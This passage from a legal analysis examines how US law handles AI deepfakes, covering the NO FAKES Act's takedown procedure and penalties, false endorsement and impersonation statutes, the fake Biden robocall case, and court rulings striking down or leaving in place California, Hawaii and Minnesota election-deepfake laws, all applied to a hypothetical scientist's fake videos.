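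Even after a valid counter-notice, YouTube may choose whether to restore the video, and it must wait at least 14 days after receiving the counter-notice before doing so. If Dr A sues, YouTube must keep the video down to retain its protection, even if no judge has ruled on anything. Copyright law has a similar procedure, but there a platform that wants full protection from its user's claims must restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

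The delay helps Dr A because the fake stays offline until after the vote, but it also harms a satirist whose lawful video of a candidate is taken down ten days before an election.

The bill penalizes dishonest complaints. Someone who knowingly misrepresents an important point in a notice owes $25,000 or the resulting losses and legal fees, whichever is higher. Failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The same penalty applies to counter-notices, so a person who posts a fake risks more by dishonestly defending it in a counter-notice than by posting it.

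### Penalties

A successful plaintiff can recover a fixed sum or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. The U.S. Senate text sets these fixed sums for publishing a replica:

| Defendant | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company or other body that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
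| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

For unlawful tools, the same amounts apply to each product or service, and an online service that made no good-faith effort owes a flat $750,000.

Most individual makers would therefore owe $5,000 for a video, however many people watched it. That is more than California's $750 minimum, but it would not pay for much of a lawsuit. Two other provisions may matter more to Dr A. A court could add punitive damages if the defendant acted wilfully and with malice, fraud or knowledge that he was breaking the law. It would also have to order a losing defendant to pay her reasonable legal fees, while she would have to pay his only if she lost and had not sued in good faith. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the video or should have discovered it.

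### The dispute over free speech

Cruz argued on 30 September that the bill was not ready. According to Raw Story, he worried that it might apply to AI images and videos like those Donald Trump shares on social media, or to satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and said it had already been through hearings and committee revision.

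Blackburn's answer fits the fake doctors who sell supplements, but the bill covers much more than scams because a plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. Cruz's example of The Onion also needs qualifying, because its written articles are not digital replicas and its videos could rely on the exclusion for satire. It is less clear how dependable that exclusion is.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the exclusions form a closed list, and that the First Amendment does not require speech to be "bona fide" or "consistent with the public interest". A person who dislikes a critical video could argue that it serves no public interest. The closed list could also miss some art. For example, a drama in which a replica of a real senator rules an imaginary country isn't a biography, and its director may not mean it as commentary. Copyright law handles unexpected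 cases like this through fair use, a defence that judges can extend to new kinds of work.

A defendant could still invoke the First Amendment directly, but that helps only if the dispute reaches a judge. Platforms would decide most disputes over online videos, which is the main concern of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF fears a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a lawful video can get it removed by complaining, because platforms have good reason to remove videos before checking whether a complaint is valid. In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Mullin (2026) announced that EFF had joined a coalition letter asking the committee not to advance the bill.

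EFF also says that the bill does not protect a platform's judgement in difficult cases. This is nearly right, but the bill does limit a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believes that a video is not a digital replica. It gives no similar protection to a platform that reasonably believes a realistic video is satire, although that will often be the harder judgement.

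The sponsors point to the counter-notice as a safeguard for speech. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, also cites a faked recording of a Baltimore school principal as the kind of harm the bill is meant to address. This is a strong example for the sponsors because a principal is not a celebrity and nobody was using his voice to sell anything. The counter-notice is less convincing as a safeguard because it requires a notary and lets the platform decide whether to restore the video. Congress could address much of EFF's objection by requiring platforms to restore a video after a valid counter-notice unless the complainant sues, as copyright law in effect does.

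Some critics worry about performers as well as satirists. In a letter on the 2025 version, the Center for Democracy and Technology and other groups warned that performers and their heirs could lose control over rights they already have (CDT, 2025). The committee's 2026 amendments address part of this problem by stopping creditors from taking a living person's right in a bankruptcy and no longer letting an agent sign an adult's licence for them. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group that joined the 2025 letter, still considers the current draft a risk to satire (Freiberger, *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes*).

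The bill's supporters include OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose open letter supporting it drew more than 16,000 signatures. ArcaMax also lists TikTok and YouTube as supporters. The platforms have reason to support the bill because it would give them one national procedure and protect them if they follow it.

The two sides have also argued over AI videos of Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass from the city's 2026 mayoral race. The bill has no general exemption for election videos. An obvious cartoon of a candidate falls outside its definition of a replica. The maker of a realistic video would have to rely on the exclusion for commentary and satire, and the candidate could argue that a misleading video does not serve the public interest. If the candidate complained near the end of a campaign, a platform might remove the video and leave it down past election day. The bill would leave state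 laws on election deepfakes in place.

### Dr A's first three videos

Video 2, the labelled satire, should be lawful because it is satire, not because it is labelled. If the label reads only "Made with AI" and the script contains no recognisable joke or criticism, Dr A could win under the bill even though no viewer was fooled. She would almost certainly lose a defamation case over the same video.

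The outcome for Video 3, the unlabelled satire, would depend on its script, much as in defamation law. If the fake Dr A calmly cites newer tests, the maker will find it hard to show that the satire is bona fide. Unlike in defamation law, Dr A could have the video removed first and the maker would have to argue afterwards, provided that she had considered in good faith whether it was satire.

The bill would help her most with Video 1. Defamation law may not cover a calm, respectable recantation, and most publicity laws require a commercial use, but the bill has neither limit. It would also make it easier for her to find out who posted the video. If she gave a court clerk a copy of her notice and a sworn statement that she would use the name only to protect her rights under the act, the clerk would have to issue a subpoena to the platform. Many courts require a judge to examine the evidence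 first in defamation cases, but the bill does not, so an anonymous speaker might challenge the subpoena process under the First Amendment.

In the original version of the case, however, the maker emailed Video 1 privately to a dozen legislators. The bill covers replicas that someone displays, distributes or otherwise makes available to the public, and a court may well decide that a dozen private emails do not count.

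The act could even take a state claim away from Dr A. It would override state claims that protect a person's voice and likeness against digital replicas in an "expressive work", a term it does not define. It exempts state law that already existed on 2 January 2025. That exception would cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the Illinois law, which took effect one day before the cut-off, but not Utah's right to consent, which dates from May 2026. If a court classed the fake recantation as an expressive work, Dr A could lose the Utah claim, which may be her best chance against a fake that its maker sent only by private email.

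## False endorsement, fraud and posing as an official

Critics of the NO FAKES Act object that it would cover replicas that deceive nobody. Existing laws against misleading advertising, fraud and posing as an official are narrower because they punish deception, usually deception meant to gain money or misuse a public office. This makes them easier to defend under the First Amendment than laws on political speech. In *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court said the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Several justices in *United States v. Alvarez* also defended the ban on posing as a federal officer because it protects the government's work.

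### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, lets a person sue a seller who uses a name, symbol or misleading description that is likely to confuse people about her "sponsorship, or approval" of the seller's goods. Courts call this false endorsement, and they treat a well-known face or voice much like a brand. Tom Waits won both a false endorsement claim and a publicity claim against Frito-Lay, but the appeals court struck out the $100,000 awarded for false endorsement because his publicity damages already covered the same harm.

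The plaintiff must show that confusion is likely, but not that anyone was actually confused. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a federal appeals court in California listed eight factors, including how well the intended customers know the plaintiff, how her fame relates to the product, how closely the likeness resembles her and what the defendant intended. In a deepfake case, resemblance favours the plaintiff, and intent usually does too. A little-known expert will find it harder to show that the intended customers know her. In *Souza v. Exotic Island Enterprises* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York ruled against models who had sued a strip club for advertising with their photographs, because they had not shown that enough people recognised them. Dr A could reply that the video gives her name and title, so viewers don't need to know her face.

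Many courts also require an expert suing for false endorsement to have a commercial interest to protect, as the Supreme Court required for false advertising claims in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014). Beverly Stayart, who had published genealogical research and campaigned for animals, sued Yahoo because searches for her name produced links to pornography and drug advertisements. In *Stayart v. Yahoo!* (2010), a federal appeals court held that her good name was not a commercial asset. An academic who lives on her salary and turns down outside work may lose for the same reason, while one who consults, sells books or speaks for a fee has a stronger claim.

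Her employer may have an easier case, because a university can sue over its own trademark if the fake shows its name or logo. The law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026) notes that intellectual property law may offer companies remedies when someone uses AI to impersonate their representatives.

### Jack Daniel's and the parody defence

Makers of films and songs have long had a defence against trademark claims. Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two dancers who imitated her and Fred Astaire. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), a federal appeals court protected the title because it was relevant to the film and did not explicitly mislead anyone about her involvement. Other courts extended this test to the contents of creative works, and defendants who passed it could win without a full inquiry into whether consumers were likely to be confused.

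*Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023) narrowed that defence. VIP sold a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with the name "Bad Spaniels" and jokes about dog excrement on the label. A lower court had applied the *Rogers* test because the toy was humorous. The Supreme Court unanimously held, in an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, that the test does not apply when a defendant uses someone's trademark as a brand for its own goods. Courts must then apply the ordinary confusion analysis, but they still consider the parody, because shoppers seldom think that a company is mocking itself. When the case returned to Arizona in 2025, the judge found confusion unlikely but still ruled against VIP, on the separate ground that the toy damaged the whiskey's reputation.

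For a deepfake, the result may depend on whether the maker uses the person's identity as his own brand, as the YouTube channel called "Dr. Avi Loeb" arguably did. A satirical film about Dr A, released under its director's name, could still rely on the *Rogers* test, although the Supreme Court left open whether that test is correct. A satirist who sells nothing may not need *Rogers*. A court dismissed Joseph Farah's Lanham Act claim against Esquire because the magazine's blog post was not commercial speech.

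None of this helps the maker of Video 4, in which Dr A endorses a product, because the video is an advertisement and contains no joke. Even a label such as "made with AI" might not protect him, since viewers could still think she consented. If Dr A has a commercial interest, she has a strong claim, and the possible remedies include the seller's profits.

She can also ask for an order to stop the advertisement before trial. Since 2020, courts have presumed that waiting would cause a plaintiff irreparable harm if she shows that she will probably win her Lanham Act case. Judges are much more willing to halt a misleading advertisement early than an alleged libel. As with her publicity claim, though, she first has to find someone responsible.

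People who buy a product because of a false endorsement are victims too. Federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud against anyone who uses electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception, even without a special deepfake law. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. *Fake CEOs and Lawyers Tricked Companies Worldwide Into Sending $129M* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that US prosecutors brought fraud charges in an alleged $129 million scheme that used AI voices and video to imitate executives and lawyers.

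### Pretending to be a federal officer

Under section 912 of the federal criminal code, a person who "falsely assumes or pretends to be" a federal officer or employee commits a crime only if he also "acts as such" or, in the pretended role, "demands or obtains any money, paper, document, or thing of value", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2021). The maximum prison sentence is three years.

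William Harmon allegedly claimed to be an Air Force sergeant and a prisoner of war recently back from Vietnam. A trial judge dismissed four of the seven counts against him. In *United States v. William Jerome Harmon* (1974), a federal appeals court agreed that a charge of posing as a federal official fails unless it describes something the defendant did in his false role. Under this rule, a man who falsely tells strangers in a bar that he runs the Food and Drug Administration has not committed the crime, but he probably has if he also orders the bar to close.

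Prosecutors may not have to prove that someone posing as a federal official intended to cheat anyone out of money. Congress removed the words "intent to defraud" from the federal impersonation law in 1948, according to *United States v. Wilkes*. The revisers thought a 1943 Supreme Court decision had made the words meaningless by reading them very broadly. A separate section on posing as a foreign diplomat still contains them.

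A caller who uses an agency head's face and voice in a live video meeting is plainly pretending to be that official. It is less clear whether someone who posts a deepfake of an official is doing the same. The maker of Video 5 posts a fake recording of the agency head announcing a rule. He posts it under his own account name or anonymously, and never claims to hold office. A prosecutor could argue that he is speaking as the official, just as the caller does, and that announcing a rule is an official act. The defence would answer that forging an officer's statement is different from pretending to be the officer, and judges tend to resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. An account that carries the agency's name and seal would strengthen the prosecution's case.

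This question may stay open for some time because prosecutors rarely use the section. *18 USC Sec. 912*, from TRAC, a group that compiles federal enforcement records, shows 21 prosecutions and 16 convictions in fiscal 2026 up to June. The section also covers only federal officers, so if the official in Video 5 runs a state agency, prosecutors need a state law.

### California's online-impersonation law

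California's Penal Code section 528.5, in force since 2011, protects private people as well as officials. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and without consent credibly impersonates another actual person" online to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in jail, or both. The victim can also sue for damages and an injunction, which 18 U.S.C. section 912 does not allow.

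Unlike section 912, the California law does not require any act in an official role. It also applies outside commerce, because a person can intend harm without selling anything. It may help Dr A against Video 1, her false recantation, depending on how the maker distributes it. The law counts an impersonation as credible only if someone would reasonably believe, or did believe, that the *defendant* was the person impersonated. The maker fits that definition well if he emails the video to legislators from an address in Dr A's name. He fits it less well if he posts the video as "leaked footage", because viewers believe they are watching Dr A but don't think she posted it.

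Requiring a harmful purpose helps such laws survive constitutional challenges. A Texas appeals court upheld a comparable statute in *Ex parte Bradshaw* (2016). An obvious parody account should be safe in California because no reasonable person would mistake it for the real person.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has had a rule against impersonating governments and businesses since April 2024. The rule forbids anyone in commerce from posing as a government body or officer, or from misrepresenting that such a body or officer endorses something. The second prohibition avoids the difficulty with section 912, because a seller who posts a fake of an agency head praising a product has misrepresented an endorsement even if he never pretended to be that person.

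The FTC can seek refunds for victims and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but victims can't sue under the rule themselves. The rule also applies to misleading advertising that doesn't involve AI. The consumer group Truth in Advertising found in September 2026 that 120 of 141 active passport couriers had used deceptive marketing, such as names and seals that suggested a government connection.

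Dr A is neither a government nor a business, so the FTC's existing ban on impersonating them does not cover Dr A. In early 2024 the FTC proposed to cover individuals too, in its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). It cited surging complaints and warned that deepfakes could make the problem much worse. The FTC decided not to proceed for the time being with a second proposal, which would have made companies liable for supplying the means of impersonation, and then held a hearing on 17 January 2025. Almost two years later, the ban on impersonating individuals is still only a proposal.

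In September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it might update the rule to address platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. The notice is an early step to gather comments, and it concerns the impersonation of governments and businesses. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* supports new duties for search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces.

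The FTC has other powers over Video 4. It can act against deceptive advertising, and a separate 2024 rule forbids businesses from creating or selling fake testimonials, including ones attributed to celebrities. Extending the impersonation rule would still make it easier to recover money for people who bought a product because of a fake expert. The extension would not cover Video 1, which has no connection with commerce.

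### The fake Biden robocall

The best-known American case of an impersonated official began on 20 January 2024, three days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. About 75 minutes later, the magician sent back two recordings in a copy of President Joe Biden's voice. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The message told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and included one of Biden's favourite words, "malarkey".

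On Sunday evening a company working for Kramer placed 9,581 calls. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, Kramer had the calls display the number of a former state Democratic chair. He chose that number because its owner was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Confused voters called the number back, and the former chair spent that evening and the next day correcting the message.

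On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law restricting calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", covers AI-generated voices. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that a telemarketer may still use a cloned voice with the prior written consent of the person called, although news reports often described the ruling as a ban. The ruling does not require consent from the person whose voice the caller has copied.

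In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but under a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to display false numbers with intent to defraud or cause harm. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. It treated the cloned voice as evidence of Kramer's intent, and it did not have to show that anyone had stayed home from the polls. Kramer never contested the proposed fine. The statute would not have applied if he had posted the same recording on social media, because he would have displayed no false number. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls, settled for $1 million.

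State prosecutors had less success. They charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count on 13 June 2025, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and told the jury he had meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the race.

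Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't establish that any of these arguments was right. Still, the case shows how much the wording of an impersonation law can matter. Biden was the sitting president and his voice was unmistakable, but the charge was impersonating a *candidate*, and the defence could dispute whether he was one.

Kramer later lost a civil case over the same calls, brought by three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group. The League announced that a federal court had found violations of the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws. The court awarded the voters damages and permanently barred Kramer from making similar calls nationwide. The ruling has limited value as a precedent because Kramer never appeared to defend himself and the court entered judgment by default, although the League called it a critical precedent.

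### Impostors who contact officials directly

More recent impostors have sent private messages to a few powerful people. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were using texts and AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior US officials, often to get into other officials' accounts. That summer someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable, the impostor used the messaging app Signal and left voicemails for at least two of the five.

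Section 912 fits this conduct much better than it fits Video 5. The impostor claimed to be Rubio, and dealing with foreign ministers is part of Rubio's job. Even if the impostor obtained only information, that may be enough, since a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Sheker* (1980) that information can be a "thing of value". Catching the impostor is a greater obstacle to prosecution than meeting that requirement.

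### AI posing as a licensed professional

Some states have extended an older kind of impersonation law, the ban on practising a profession without a licence, to AI. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using titles or wording that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. A 2025 Nevada law prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois went further that year and barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it.

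Legislators wrote these laws mainly for chatbots that present themselves as doctors or therapists, usually invented ones. A fake of a real doctor giving medical advice could also fall under the California law, but a court would have to decide whether someone who merely posts a generated video has "deployed" an AI system. The laws are meant to protect patients, not the doctor being impersonated. They don't help Dr A, because computer scientists don't need a licence.

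### The invented rule in Video 5

Which laws apply to Video 5 depends mostly on what its maker wants. Suppose the fake agency head announces that every small business must register within a week, and a link below the video collects a $200 fee. Prosecutors can charge wire fraud, and the FTC can invoke its impersonation rule. Section 912 may also apply, since the maker demands money in an official's name. None of these laws requires the government to prove that the video was made with AI.

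Suppose the maker collects no fee but has bet that a company's shares will fall, and the invented rule would ruin that company. He has still deceived people for profit, and prosecutors could charge him with securities fraud.

If he only wants to cause confusion or turn the public against the agency, the case is much weaker. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the FTC rule requires a link to commerce. The remaining options are section 912, though it's unclear whether it covers posted recordings, and state impersonation laws, which have their own conditions. The agency head could sue for defamation only if announcing the rule would damage her reputation, and an ordinary regulation, even an unpopular one, probably wouldn't. The agency's quickest remedy would be to publish a denial.

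## Election deepfake laws and why courts strike them down

Most fraud laws don't cover a fake that is meant to confuse people but not to take their money. Many states have tried to close this gap at election time by banning deceptive deepfakes or requiring labels on them. Federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana have ruled against such laws. The California and Hawaii rulings rely on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court protected lies about military medals.

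### The rule from Alvarez

At a public meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a board member of a California water district, introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served, and the Stolen Valor Act made his claim about the medal a crime. Six Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the Act, but they split four to two over the reason.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to exclude false statements as a whole from First Amendment protection. Fraud and defamation laws punish falsehoods, but they also require a harm that the law recognises, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. For other lies, Kennedy wanted the government to show that a restriction was actually necessary to prevent the injury. He thought the Stolen Valor Act wasn't, because the public had already ridiculed Alvarez and the government could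 publish an online list of real medal recipients.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a more lenient test. He asked whether the Stolen Valor Act harmed speech out of proportion to its benefits, and whether a narrower law could achieve the same goal. He observed that most laws against lying either require proof that the lie hurt a particular person or apply only where lies are especially likely to do harm, as in court. The Act had no such limit and covered even a boast to one's family. Congress responded in 2013 with a version that punishes only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

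Breyer added that political lies are more likely than most lies to change what people do, but that prosecuting them is also more dangerous. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether his opinion or Kennedy's controls. The disagreement may not matter for election speech. Judge David Stras wrote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026) that neither opinion is binding on its own, but that a law against false political speech must still pass strict scrutiny.

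### Whom the election laws protect

Texas passed the first state law on election deepfakes in 2019, and by the end of 2025 more than two dozen states had one. Most of these laws protect candidates, and some also cover election officials and voting equipment, but few legislators seem to have had scientists in mind.

Suppose voters are deciding a ballot measure on AI safety, and Video 1, in which Dr A recants, appears on social media a week before the vote. California's law would not have covered it, because Dr A is neither a candidate nor an official. Hawaii's law covered a fake of any individual if it supported or opposed a ballot question, so it might have applied if a judge regarded the recantation as advocacy. Minnesota's law covers any "depicted individual" if the person spreading the fake intends to influence an election result.

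None of the three would help her in the original version of the case, where the vote takes place in a legislature.

### Kohls v. Bonta: California's AB 2839

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). On 17 September Newsom signed two bills. AB 2655 imposed duties on large platforms, and AB 2839 applied to people who post or repost deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, the case page published by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law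 Institute.

AB 2839 prohibited "materially deceptive" election material, defined as audio or video digitally created or altered so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The ban covered fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials or voting machines that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

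Satire was lawful only with a label stating that it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The label also had to meet a minimum size. Kohls's lawyers say the legislature removed a full exception for satire after talks with Newsom's office.

Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert then joined the case. Mendez ruled for them and the original plaintiff in August 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

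The judge first noted that the law applied only to speech about candidates and elections, which made it content-based and normally triggers strict scrutiny. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look foolish but allowed ones that made her look heroic. And it favoured certain speakers, since candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters faced no damages.

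California replied that AB 2839 resembled the old laws on defamation and fraud. Mendez thought it went well beyond both. Defamation law compensates a person for harm to her reputation, whereas AB 2839 covered material that was merely likely to cause harm, including harm to electoral prospects, which is hard to measure. Fraud requires that a victim relied on the lie. Both also limit who can sue, but AB 2839 let almost anyone sue and so become what he called a "censorship czar". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, compared AB 2839 to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

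Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The law failed because the state could have done less. Mendez suggested several narrower versions:

- a ban on false speech that actually interferes with voting, or that coerces or intimidates voters;
- a ban limited to checkable facts about voting, such as the date or the place;
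- a right to sue that belongs only to candidates whom unprotected false speech has actually harmed.

The state could also pay for public education about AI or rely on fact-checkers. It had not shown that it tried any of these options before imposing what he called "complete censorship".

### Labels as compelled speech

As a fallback, California argued that a satirist could simply add the label. It asked the US District Court for the Eastern District of California to review the label requirement less strictly, as judges do with disclosure rules like those that make campaigns name their donors. Judge Mendez refused because requiring someone to say something changes the content of their speech, which triggers strict scrutiny outside commercial advertising, even if the required words are true.

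Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". The size rule made this problem worse, because the label would have filled the screen in many of the videos. In 2019 a federal appeals court had rejected a health warning that would have covered only 20% of a soft-drink advertisement.

The state then offered to give up the size rule and keep the rest. Mendez answered that the remaining rule would require labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive people. His objection makes sense only if the ban itself has already been struck down, since AB 2839 otherwise prohibited those fakes outright. His answer leaves open whether a state could require a modest label on every deceptive deepfake, funny or not. Such a rule would not single out satire, but by Mendez's reasoning it would still have to pass strict scrutiny.

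### Too vague to follow

Mendez also found AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell in advance what it prohibited. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please her supporters and alienate everyone else, so nobody could predict whether it would harm her chances of winning. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video, which had prompted the lawsuit, the lawyer took no position.

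His order protects only the three plaintiffs. In theory, California could still enforce AB 2839 against others, though any defendant would cite the ruling. The state appealed in September 2025, but the dispute in the appeals court is about AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. A decision may therefore leave the ruling on AB 2839 in place. The lawyers were still filing briefs in March 2026.

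### Babylon Bee v. Lopez: Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's legislators avoided some of California's mistakes. Act 191, passed in 2024, did not on its face distinguish between fakes that help a candidate and fakes that hurt one. It required recklessness, and only the person depicted, candidates, officials, and organisations representing voters likely to be deceived could sue. It applied from February of each election year until the general election, and a first offence was a petty misdemeanour.

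The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about Hawaii politics, challenged the Act. O'Brien wanted to share AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the Act down on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply again, in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

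The state first argued that the Act covered only fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe, and so did not apply to satire. Park noted that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news and that the Act had no exception for satire. The state had also never ruled out prosecuting the plaintiffs. That was enough to let them sue without first breaking the law.

Hawaii conceded that the Act regulated speech based on its subject. Park added that it would probably favour some viewpoints in practice, since candidates would not sue over deepfakes that helped them. She agreed that the state had a compelling interest, although the record did not show that the legislature had considered any actual deepfakes before passing the Act. The state again lost on the question of narrower alternatives. Its own expert agreed that people with better media skills are less likely to believe political deepfakes,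 and objected mainly that teaching those skills costs more than a ban. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not restrict speech merely to save money or effort.

The state argued that much of what Act 191 prohibited was already defamation, which the First Amendment does not protect. But Park took this as a sign that the existing defamation law might be enough. Hawaii also had a law against publishing false information about how to vote or about a candidate's withdrawal, and the state offered no evidence that these laws were inadequate.

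The Act was also very broad. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it reached a private message seen by one person. A speaker was liable for acting "in reckless disregard of the risk of harming" a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people voted, which is the purpose of most political speech. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii found this standard too vague, because speakers would have to estimate a political risk and officials could second-guess them.

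Park's order bars the state officials in the case from enforcing the Act at all, and not only against the Bee and O'Brien.

### Kohls v. Ellison: why Minnesota's law is still in force

Ten days later, a federal appeals court left in place a similar 2023 Minnesota law, section 609.771. It defines a deepfake as a recording or image "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something a person really said or did. Spreading one without that person's consent is a crime in the 90 days before an election, and in some other periods, if the purpose is to injure a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. The person depicted can also sue to enforce it, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, so the statute would give an impersonated scientist a role in enforcement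 that California's did not.

Kohls challenged this law too, over the same Harris video, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled copy. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the case. A trial judge refused, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reprints much of the opinion.

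Kohls lost because he labels his videos. The court reasoned that a reasonable person who saw the label would not believe the words were real, so the statute does not apply to his videos and he had no standing to challenge it. He also argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he had no evidence of lost income.

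Franson had standing because a reasonable person might have believed the unlabelled copy. But she waited 16 months to sue, and a person who asks for an emergency order has to act urgently. She argued that amendments in 2024 had changed the situation. The court replied that the amendments changed only the timing and the penalties, and that she knew what the law prohibited in 2023 because she had voted for it.

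The court did not decide whether the Minnesota law is constitutional. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for First Amendment guidance, but Chief Judge Steven Colloton answered that the court does not give guidance it doesn't need for its decision. Franson can still ask for a permanent injunction, and her delay may count for less at that stage. The full court declined to rehear the appeal without giving reasons. The trial judge is holding the case for possible coordination with a separate challenge by Musk's X Corp., according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

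The California and Minnesota decisions are hard to reconcile on satire. Officials in both states argued that their laws did not cover Kohls's parody video of Harris. Mendez disagreed, partly because California had earlier told him that a voter could have thought the video was real. The Eighth Circuit accepted Minnesota's argument because the video was labelled. Its reading protects Video 2, Dr A's labelled satire, but doesn't protect the maker of Video 3, who left the label off. Minnesota doesn't require satirists to label their work, but cautious ones will now do so, which comes close to the compelled label that Mendez rejected.

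### What a later Eighth Circuit ruling means for Minnesota

Six months later, three different judges on the same appeals court ruled against another Minnesota election law. The statute made it a crime, within 60 days of an election, to spread information that the speaker knows is false in order to stop someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance believes that the state constitution bars people from voting until they finish their sentences, including any time under supervision after prison. A state law lets them vote once they leave prison, and the Alliance feared prosecution for saying that they still can't legally vote.

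Stras ordered a preliminary injunction for the group. He held that false statements about voting are not a traditional category of unprotected speech, and that the law differed from a fraud statute because it applied even if nobody acted on the lie. Minnesota has contact details for everyone under supervision, so it could have reached them directly. He also objected that the law let a judge forbid speech in advance on only a "reasonable basis" for expecting a violation. Close to an election, even a temporary order might last until the speech no longer mattered.

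The decision casts some doubt on Mendez's suggestion that a ban limited to facts about voting would be safer. But the Alliance's claim was a disputed reading of the law, and a state could more easily defend a ban on announcing the wrong election date.

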